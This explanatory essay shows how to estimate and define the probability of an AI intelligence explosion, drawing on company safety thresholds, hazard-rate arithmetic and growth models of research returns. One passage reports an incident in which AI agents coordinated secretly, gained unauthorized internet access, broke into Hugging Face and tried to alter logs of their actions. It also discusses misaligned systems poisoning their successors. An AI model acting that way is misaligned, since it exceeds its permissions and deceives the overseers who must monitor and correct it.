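# Estimating the probability of rapid recursive self-improvement when it is judged low but may be underestimated

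## What the risk is and what a low estimate of it means

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. An intelligence explosion is the rapid form of that loop, in which years of AI progress happen within months. Nobody has seen one. Many people who have estimated its probability have called it low and the possible damage extreme, and some of them suspect their own estimate is too low. Companies and governments plan around these estimates anyway, so it matters exactly what each person is calling low.

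### The feedback loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) made this argument decades before current AI systems existed. It describes a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

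He did not mean it mainly as a warning, since his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. People who quote him often drop his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and it did not.

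Good's reasoning establishes that the machine could improve on its own design, but not how fast, or whether each improvement would be as easy to find as the one before. Good also assumed a machine that already outclasses people at everything, while the current version of the argument requires much less. Researchers at an AI company give an AI system part of their work, such as writing code, running experiments and producing training data. The work goes faster, so the company finishes a better model sooner. Its staff start using that model at once, usually before the public can. The new model takes over a larger share of the work, and the next one arrives even sooner.

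The first steps toward recursive self-improvement are already routine. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, relay figures that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, measured itself. AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the share of research and development (R&D) work that they complete with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% to 26% within half a year. Human researchers still run the process, and the AI models act largely as their assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). That newspaper reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs its successor with no human involvement. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026),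 in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, use it more broadly and count partial help, such as an AI system preparing better training data for the next one. The broader definition is more practical for estimating the risk, because progress could speed up a great deal while humans are still involved.

Chan and colleagues give the fullest current statement of the concern. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They concentrate on software, meaning the data, algorithms and code that go into a model, because better chips require building factories, which takes years, while a company can use a better model for research almost immediately. In the mechanism they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those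 systems enlarge the workforce again.

They also estimate how large that workforce could be. OpenAI alone has the computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) a day, and a model produces about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That makes the workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. Leading AI companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI system with expert research ability would need no more computing power than today's systems do, which may not hold. The number of workers is also a poor guide to progress, because 20 million researchers would duplicate one another's work and queue for the same computers.

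Chan and colleagues take this kind of objection seriously and list four frictions. Discoveries get harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones. Experiments need computing power and data, which may not grow as fast as the workforce. Some tasks may be hard to automate and hold up all the others. And some processes take time, such as training runs, which can last three months or more. They call the evidence on these frictions mixed and in places indirect, and conclude only that an explosion is possible and consistent with what researchers know so far. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the gains from each round exceed the growing difficulty of the next, which researchers try to measure with growth models.

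Genewein and colleagues add that runaway growth in natural, finite systems usually meets limits early and flattens into an S-shaped curve. This is a good reason to doubt infinite growth but a weaker reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, since nobody knows when progress in AI research would start to slow. If it slowed late, years of progress could still happen in months.

### Why a fast version could be catastrophic

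Advanced AI carries risks at any speed, but faster progress leaves less time for the work that keeps those risks in check, and much of that work takes the same amount of time however fast the models improve. At ten times today's pace, a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model properly. By the time the tests ended, the field would have advanced by more than a year's progress at today's pace. The developer could wait for the results and fall behind its competitors, or it could let an untested model start work on the next one. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026), warns that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced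 models increase", in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Testing before public release would not solve this, because the model does its research inside the company first. Chan and colleagues fear that a misaligned system (one whose aims differ from what its developers intended) could "poison" the development of its successors, and that as people do less of the research, they would lose the chance and the skill to notice. They cite an incident in July 2026 as an example of how containment can fail. OpenAI had set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, supposedly in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their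 actions. The incident bears on the risk because monitoring and security failed when no intelligence explosion was under way and developers had the ordinary amount of time to prepare.

Outside the laboratory, Chan and colleagues expect defences to lag where they depend on physical work. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and inject them one recipient at a time. They also worry that an intelligence explosion could let one party vastly outthink the rest before the others had responded. The checks that states, companies and branches of government place on one another would then stop working. They include human extinction among the possible outcomes.

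### Three claims that go by the name "low risk"

When an assessor writes that the risk is low, the sentence may stand for any of these:

1. A given AI model will not cause a catastrophe now.
2. An intelligence explosion is unlikely within the next few years.
3. An intelligence explosion, if it came, would probably not be catastrophic.

A claim about a given model concerns its present ability, so people can test it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and checks what developers say about them, tested one such claim from Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence for it was inadequate, because a survey of staff had too small a sample and had counted a missing answer as a "no". Other evidence persuaded METR,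 including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key research field. So a judgement of "very low" can be right even where the published case for it is weak. It also goes out of date quickly, since it covers that model and less capable ones but nothing that Anthropic built later.

The claim that an explosion is unlikely within a few years is a forecast, and tests of present models cannot settle it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, starts from Good's passage and gives reasons for doubt. He argues that recent gains come largely from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding, and that skill at those tasks may not carry over to the rest of research. He cites an experiment in which AI agents received the research questions of unpublished human papers and had to design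 and run the studies themselves. The original researchers then graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. This is evidence against the idea that AI systems can already do research alone. It is weaker evidence against a loop in which people still choose the questions while AI systems do most of the remaining work.

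The claim that an explosion would be harmless, or at least survivable, has the least evidence behind it, because there is no precedent to study. Chan and colleagues, though alarmed, give several arguments for it: AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields long before they do so in general, which would give society time; laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation might hold back the effects of even a very capable system; AI might speed up safety research too; and rival developers might catch up fast enough to preserve a balance of power. Good went further and expected an explosion to rescue humanity. Any of these could prove true, but an assessor who relies on them should say so, because the "low" estimate then depends on hope about an explosion's consequences rather than on its likelihood.

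Someone can consistently accept that current models pose little catastrophic risk and still doubt that an explosion is unlikely soon. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a measured level of AI-driven acceleration that the company had set in advance as a reason to reassess. Crossing the threshold would not amount to an explosion and would not change the verdict on the July models, but it would make it harder to maintain that an explosion is unlikely soon.

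### Putting a number on it

In an invented example, an analyst keeps a national government's risk register, which lists each risk with its likelihood, impact, owner and response. She enters a probability of 5% for an intelligence explosion within three years. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%) that expresses how strongly she expects the event. Odds express the same belief as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19.

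An analyst is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about one in twenty of the events to which she gives 5% occur. A single event can't show whether she is. Good's failed forecast for the twentieth century therefore does not by itself make him a bad forecaster, since he claimed only that the machine was more probable than not. Staying calibrated is hard in a field that moves this fast. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) observes that people soon treat startling abilities as unremarkable and so lose their sense of how quickly AI is improving.

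Even a very sceptical analyst should not set the probability of rapid recursive self-improvement at zero. Bayesian statisticians, including Good, treat a probability as a degree of belief that a person revises on new evidence, and no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Gizmodo reports that Good gave even the existence of God a small positive probability for this reason.

Her 5% covers only the arrival of an explosion. To get the probability of a catastrophe by this route she must multiply it by the probability that an explosion, once it came, would be catastrophic. If she puts that at 20%, the product is 1%. A colleague who shares her 5% but thinks catastrophe 60% likely after an explosion arrives at 3%. Both might write "low" in the register, and they would be three times apart on the danger while agreeing completely on the forecast. (These figures, too, are illustrative.)

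### Who makes the estimates

Forecasting panels put the same question to many people, including AI specialists and forecasters with good records, and publish the spread of answers. Officials and researchers use the results when they cannot estimate a probability from how often something has happened before.

AI companies estimate the risk from their own models to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to continue. For example, Anthropic has an early-warning threshold, which Rodriguez describes as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. The companies hold nearly all the relevant data, but they also have products to sell, and Anthropic has shares to sell in November 2026.

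Outside evaluators such as METR use their own estimates to check the companies' estimates. METR takes no payment for this work, but it depends on the companies for access to their models, which they let it use for free. A company may also keep the evaluator from publishing what it has seen.

Governments need estimates of this risk to set rules, prepare for emergencies and rank it against others in a register. Bengio and colleagues lead the International AI Safety Report, which is meant to give policymakers timely evidence and is backed by thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Chan and colleagues think governments still see too little, because substantial automation could happen inside a company without any outward sign. They want standard reporting of how far automation has gone.

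By late 2026 these assessors no longer agree that the probability is low. Salvaggio still regards a self-sustaining loop as far from shown. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, has come to think it more likely. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she cites METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that acceleration compounds, she argues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. A doubling is still well short of years of progress within months. Much of the disagreement is about whether gains on tasks with checkable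 answers will extend to the parts of research where nobody can check the answer quickly.

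## Defining the event and the time period

"Recursive self-improvement" is too loose a phrase to put a probability on. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even where humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon fade, and in that sense its probability is already 100%. OpenAI has used the abbreviation RSI for something much stricter, stating that "Fully autonomous RSI is not happening today" (quoted in BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*). These claims can both be true because they refer to different events.

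The analyst who keeps the national risk register has the same problem. She gave 5% to "an intelligence explosion within three years". If a company announces in 2029 that its research now runs at twice its old speed, neither she nor anyone else can say whether her event has happened. So she replaces the entry with a sentence that people could judge true or false:

> Before the end of 2031, at least one AI developer makes three years' worth of AI progress, at the average pace of 2024–25, within six months.

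Three years of progress in half a year is an acceleration factor of 6 (the current pace divided by the earlier pace). She gives this event a 2% probability. Her old estimate was higher, at 5%, despite its earlier deadline, because she had been counting milder speed-ups without noticing. The event and all her figures are illustrative.

### What counts as a year of progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of increasingly capable models, shows how easily readers can misunderstand the word "progress". Version 3.0, from February 2026, set a threshold at the point where AI would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or researchers who are twice as productive. About five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) clarified in version 3.1 that it meant a doubled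 rate of progress in "aggregate AI capabilities". Doubling researchers' productivity can be very different from doubling the rate of progress when computing power is scarce.

Capabilities have no natural unit. OpenAI favours basing common capability limits on perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, alongside other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code. An assessor who relied on perplexity alone could miss an intelligence explosion that came from better reasoning.

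Another candidate is efficiency, the amount of computing power an AI system needs for a given result. Chan and colleagues list it among the signs that could reveal the start of an explosion. Ord objects that models of growing efficiency describe a "labour explosion", in which a company can run more and more copies of a system that is no smarter than before. He treats these models as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent.

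The analyst settles on an index that combines the results of many tests. Suppose the best models gained 20 points on it over 2024 and 2025 together, or 10 points a year. Three years of progress is then 30 points, and a developer that gains 30 points in six months is moving at 60 points a year:

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \frac{\text{points per year now}}{\text{points per year in the baseline period}} = \frac{60}{10} = 6$$

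She has to add two rules. First, she counts only gains beyond the best model anywhere at the start of the six months, because a developer that starts far behind could gain 30 points by copying the leaders. Second, the tests must leave room for another 30 points, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly can't score much higher even if it improves a lot.

The choice of baseline can change the factor substantially. If the field moved 1.5 times as fast in 2024–25 as it did on average over 2018–2024 (again an invented figure), Anthropic's factor of 2 becomes about 1.3 when measured against the analyst's baseline, and her factor of 6 becomes 9 when measured against Anthropic's. A baseline such as "the current rate" is worse because it changes over time. For someone who answers the question after the pace has doubled, the same factor means a pace twice as fast in absolute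 terms.

### The definitions in use

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses advances "that would otherwise take years into months or less". That definition covers both two years of advances in eleven months, a speedup of about 2 times, and five years in one month, a speedup of 60 times. This breadth does little harm in a paper that warns policymakers about a possibility, but two people estimating its probability could have very different speeds in mind. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, opens with a similarly broad description of "many years of progress at the current rate being compressed into months". A forecaster would need numbers for "many" and "months" before giving an answer.

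AI companies tie decisions about safeguards to their thresholds, and some of these thresholds are worded more exactly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts as a sign of this either "a superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generational improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". It gives four weeks as an example of the shortened time, which implies that it assumes a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

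*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company never defines "generational improvement" or says how many months "several" is, and that about three years of effective progress could accumulate before the threshold triggers. At five times the normal pace, three years of progress takes just over seven months, so the three-year figure depends on a rather long reading of "several". Three months would give 15 months of progress. The essay proposes halting instead when models succeed half the time on tasks that take a human two months, by METR's measure. Outsiders could check that more easily, but it measures ability rather than pace, and a model could reach it without any acceleration.

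Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has one level for pace and one for ability. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML is machine learning) when its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google doesn't quantify "substantially" or set a minimum duration. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. The other definitions have no cost condition, but it is a good one to include because a system that does research at a hundred times the cost of a human team would add little to the workforce.

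| Definition | Size of the speed-up | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | years of advances in "months or less" | what would otherwise happen | months or less |
| Anthropic | factor of 2 | 2018–2024 | one year |
| OpenAI, Critical, by pace | factor of 5 | 2024 | "several months" |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | "substantially" | "historical rates" | none given |
| *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, opening summary | "many years" in "months" | "the current rate" | months |
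| The analyst's event | factor of 6 | 2024–25 | six months |

The size and duration of a speedup have to be considered together. A developer could make two years of progress in one year by running at a factor of 2 throughout, or at a factor of 6 for about ten weeks and at the ordinary pace for the rest of the year. The ten-week burst would leave outsiders much less time to react. The analyst's event is also defined as an average, so three months at a factor of 2 followed by three at a factor of 10 would count.

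Companies also rewrite their thresholds. In March 2025, Anthropic's policy had one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for a dramatic acceleration in "the rate of effective scaling". Less than a year later, it adopted the wording about two years in one, and by July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Version 3.1 of Google's framework dates from April 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's dates from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) still called its framework "the foundation" of its approach in May 2026, but in August the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A forecast that a company will cross its threshold should therefore name the version, because otherwise the company can later change what counts as crossing it.

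### Causes, deadlines and pauses

A developer could also speed up by hiring more people or buying more chips, which would not be recursive self-improvement. The analyst therefore requires AI systems' research work to account for at least half of the extra speed. At a factor of 6, the extra speed is five times the baseline pace, so AI must supply at least two and a half times the baseline. According to a forecaster whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI's contribution alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of 1.8.

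The full six months must fall before the deadline, so the fast period must begin by July 1, 2031. The event must also be detectable. Developers use new models internally first, so the analyst allows one further year for company records or outside evaluators to show that it took place. If nobody finds out by then, the register will record a "no" that may be false.

Many forecasts leave out the possibility that people deliberately slow AI down. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, recently forecast that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". That is a considerable assumption, because OpenAI has already suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, as InfoCom reports.

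To get from a forecast with this condition to one without it, the analyst needs the probability of a slowdown. Suppose she thinks a substantial slowdown 30% likely, her event 2.7% likely without one and 0.4% likely with one. Then

$$0.7 \times 2.7\% + 0.3 \times 0.4\% \approx 2\%$$

She enters the overall 2% in the register because the government wants to know the risk it actually faces. A minister deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 2.7%, because the overall figure already includes an assumption about that decision.

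### Converting between time periods

Other assessors will have used other deadlines. To compare estimates, the analyst can convert them through a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate $h$ is the same every year, the probability of getting through $n$ years without the event is $(1-h)^n$, so the probability that it happens within $n$ years is

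$$P = 1-(1-h)^n$$

Her 2% covers the five years from 2027 to 2031. The annual hazard rate is therefore $h = 1 - 0.98^{1/5}$, or about 0.4%. At the same rate, the probability over ten years is $1 - 0.98^2$, or about 4%. At probabilities this small, she could have divided by five and multiplied by ten. This shortcut fails for larger probabilities. A 50% chance over five years becomes 75% over ten, while doubling it would give 100%.

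A constant rate suits a danger that stays about the same from year to year. But AI research ability has been rising, and a system too weak to sustain the loop in 2027 may be strong enough in 2031, so most of the 2% probably belongs to the later years. How the risk is spread over time has little effect on estimates up to the deadline but a very large effect on estimates beyond it. The table below uses illustrative figures for three paths, all of which give 2% by the end of 2031.

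| Yearly hazard rate | In 2027 | In 2031 | Probability by end of 2031 | Probability by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.40% | 0.40% | 2% | 4% |
| Grows by half each year | 0.15% | 0.77% | 2% | 16% |
| Doubles each year | 0.065% | 1.0% | 2% | 53% |

Nobody knows which path is right. The doubling can't continue for long, since the rate would pass 100% in the twelfth year. The hazard could even fall if research became much harder or governments restricted it. But an assessor who assumes a constant rate to extend a five-year estimate to ten years could be wrong by a factor of more than ten, even if her estimate for the years before 2031 stays the same.

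If the yearly probability stays the same, the probability of the event happening by a fixed deadline should fall as the deadline approaches. If 2027 passes without the event and the analyst still estimates 0.4% a year, her probability for the remaining four years should drop to 1.6%. If she leaves 2% in the register out of habit, she has in effect raised her yearly estimate to 0.5%.

### Speed-ups of two, three and six

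Keep everything in the analyst's sentence except the size of the speed-up, and let "sustained" mean an average over six months. A factor of 2 is then one year of progress in six months, a factor of 3 is eighteen months of progress and a factor of 6 is three years. A developer that sustains a factor of 6 has also sustained a factor of 3 and a factor of 2. The events are nested, so their probabilities can only fall or stay equal as the factor rises:

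$$P(\text{at least }2) \;\geq\; P(\text{at least }3) \;\geq\; P(\text{at least }6)$$

Suppose the analyst assigns probabilities of 80% to a sustained doubling, 20% to a factor of 3 and 2% to a factor of 6. These fall as the threshold rises, as they should, and they also imply a probability for each step. Given a sustained doubling, she thinks a factor of 3 follows in time with probability 20/80, or 25%. Given a factor of 3, she thinks a factor of 6 follows with probability 2/20, or 10%. A colleague who thinks each gain makes the next one easier will find that 10% too low, and the two can then argue about that step instead of the whole forecast. If a doubling became certain and she left both step probabilities unchanged, her probability for a factor of 6 would rise only from 2% to 2.5%.

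Company thresholds fit only partly into this order. The analyst's event is three years of progress in six months, while the speed-up in Anthropic's definition is two years of progress in one. If progress in 2024–25 was at least as fast as in 2018–2024, the analyst's event can be no more likely than some developer achieving a speed-up of the size Anthropic describes. OpenAI's Critical level has no fixed place in the order, because a superhuman research agent would reach it even if shortages of computing power kept progress slow.

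People can also appear to disagree because they define the event differently. If a colleague told the analyst that the risk was 20%, she might think he was ten times more worried than she is. But he might mean a factor of 3, to which she also gives 20%. Mowshowitz complains that people use AI "timelines" to mean anything from the automation of AI research to human extinction. The AI Futures Project distinguishes a superhuman AI researcher, which could take over AI research, from a "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. The group's forecasters expect the first in 2027 and give the second between a 35% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Neither forecast is a probability for the analyst's event, which is about the pace of progress.

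Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Daniel Kokotajlo, who contributed to the group's forecast, now expects the intelligence explosion itself in 2027. However he defines its pace, he would almost certainly give a probability far above 2% that any developer makes three years of progress in six months, given four more years for it to happen. He and the analyst also disagree about what AI systems will soon do.

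## Estimating the probability from growth models

Economists have a standard model of how research builds on earlier research, and several authors have adapted it to AI. The model gives an exact condition for progress to accelerate, and past data give a rough idea of how likely AI research is to meet it. Turning this into a probability for the analyst's register takes several more steps.

### The basic model

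Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed set of computers can do when running it, and let $E$ be research effort. The growth rate of $A$ is then

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the returns to effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. At $\lambda = 0.6$, twice the effort raises the growth rate by about half. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless effort rises to make up for it.

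While humans do the research, $E$ depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it, $E$ depends on $A$, because software that needs half the computing power lets the same computers run twice as many automated researchers. If $E$ is proportional to $A$ and the stock of computers stays fixed, the equation becomes

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up when $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Software quality doubles $r$ times each time cumulative research input doubles, so we can estimate $r$ from past research by humans without knowing $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately.

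If $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, then $r$ is 1.2, and each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.1}$, an increase of about 7%. If $\beta$ is 0.75 instead, $r$ is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.15}$, a fall of about 10%. A modest change in how fast ideas run out can therefore switch growth from accelerating to slowing.

An $r$ above 1 does not by itself mean fast progress. If the first doubling takes six months in the first case, growth reaches six times its starting rate only after 26 doublings, which take more than six years. If the first doubling takes one month, the same increase takes about a year. The analyst is asking about a factor of 6 before the end of 2031, so they need to know the starting speed as well as $r$.

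The analyst's event could happen even with $r$ below 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a case in which $r$ is 0.9 but full automation adds so many researchers at once that the first doubling of AI capacity takes only three days. Capacity doubles about 30 times in the first year, which is five years of progress at the pace when the paper was written, about six doublings a year. By the same arithmetic, about 23 of those doublings, or nearly four years of progress, fall in the first six months. That is enough for her event to occur if her index kept up with capacity, even though the loop is already slowing down. Eth and Davidson call this outcome a "fizzle".

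### Estimating r from the history of software

To estimate $r$, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software improved with how fast the number of people working on it grew. In image recognition, the computing power needed for a given result halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared this with the growth in the number of researchers and estimated $r$ at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight because it relies on the same deep learning methods as current AI systems.

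They then adjust the estimate. Improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools around the model, could double $r$. Gains in AI's capabilities, as opposed to its efficiency, could double it again. That brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past software progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing every year, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and halving the image recognition estimate is enough to take it from 1.4 to 0.7.

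Eth and Davidson, somewhat reluctantly, give a 30% to 60% probability of a software-driven explosion in a footnote. This estimate assumes that AI systems can fully automate AI research, that hardware then stays constant, and that people do not step in to prevent the explosion. They expect the probability to be higher in practice, since hardware would probably keep improving.

### From uncertain inputs to a share of draws

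If nobody knows $\lambda$ and $\beta$ exactly, a computer can try many values. Suppose the analyst fixes $\lambda$ at 0.6 and thinks $\beta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. The computer draws thousands of values of $\beta$ from that range and counts how many give an $r$ above 1. About half do, because half the range lies below 0.6. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. If she had started the range at 0.5, the share would have been a third, though she would have learned nothing new about AI. (These ranges are illustrative.)

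Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, runs the most detailed simulation of this kind. In the basic model, quantity can replace quality without limit, so enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks.

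In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the speed of research. With 90% of tasks automated and no way for extra work on one task to make up for too little on another, even unlimited AI labour can make research at most ten times faster. With the modest degree of substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of $r$, and the smaller one determines whether progress accelerates.

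To measure efficiency gains, he combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed result has fallen. He gives half the weight to the price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, better software cut that price by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The other three estimates are for training AI systems rather than running them. Together, the four estimates give a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for 1.24 doublings of staff, so the efficiency version of $r$ is 1.07.

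Published estimates for other kinds of software, which Tadepalli sets beside his own, fall on both sides of 1:

| Software | Central estimate of $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI models, efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

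Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he measures capability with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled human needs) that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then uses the time humans take on METR's test tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could still do. The capability version of $r$ is 3.45, well above 1.

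That margin is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli estimates the spread of long tasks from only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. Capability returns would drop to about 1.4 if he either used the lowest value in his range for that spread or assumed that tasks could not make up for one another at all. With both changes, they would drop to roughly 0.5. Ord also questions the measure in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He notes that a model could reach an infinite time horizon by doing METR's kind of task with perfect reliability, while still lacking abilities that those tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning on the job.

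Tadepalli draws his six inputs 200,000 times. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of the draws and capability returns in 85%. Both exceed 1 in 49% of the draws, which he counts as explosions. Only capability returns exceed 1 in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%.

Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The rest depends on how the inputs combine. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The four estimates behind this input differ widely. Three put efficiency growth at between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year. The fourth, which leaves out improvements that help only at large scale, puts it at about 9% a year. If Tadepalli had weighted all four equally, his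 central estimate of efficiency returns would have been 0.92, just below the threshold, instead of 1.07.

### How short a research cycle can get

The basic equation assumes that every small gain feeds back into research at once. If $r$ stays above 1, $A$ reaches infinity by a particular date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In the first worked case, where the first doubling takes six months, that would happen after about seven and a half years. The equation can make any accelerating growth look as if it were heading to infinity, though nobody in the field seems to expect infinite software quality.

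Ord shows how much depends on the assumption of instant feedback. Each round of the loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If the generation time has a lower limit above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains are. A singularity needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough. If the first round took two years, the second one year, the third six months and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. (Ord uses the letter $r$ for a different quantity, $1+\lambda-\beta$, which also passes 1 exactly when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.)

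Without such shrinking, a strong loop gives growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. For example, growth might be 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. Ord thinks this is the normal result of a strong loop, but the basic equation leaves it out. So rising growth rates do not show that a singularity is coming.

For the analyst, the lower limit on generation time matters more than whether a singularity is possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer completes a round every six months, and each round adds the same number of points to her index. To reach an acceleration factor of 6, the developer would need to complete a round every month. If training and testing always took at least three months, shorter rounds could only double the pace, and the rest of the speedup would have to come from larger gains per round. Eth and Davidson are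 more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 25% less time, they would fit into eight months. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero, and expects growth to settle at a fast exponential rate before it finally levels off.

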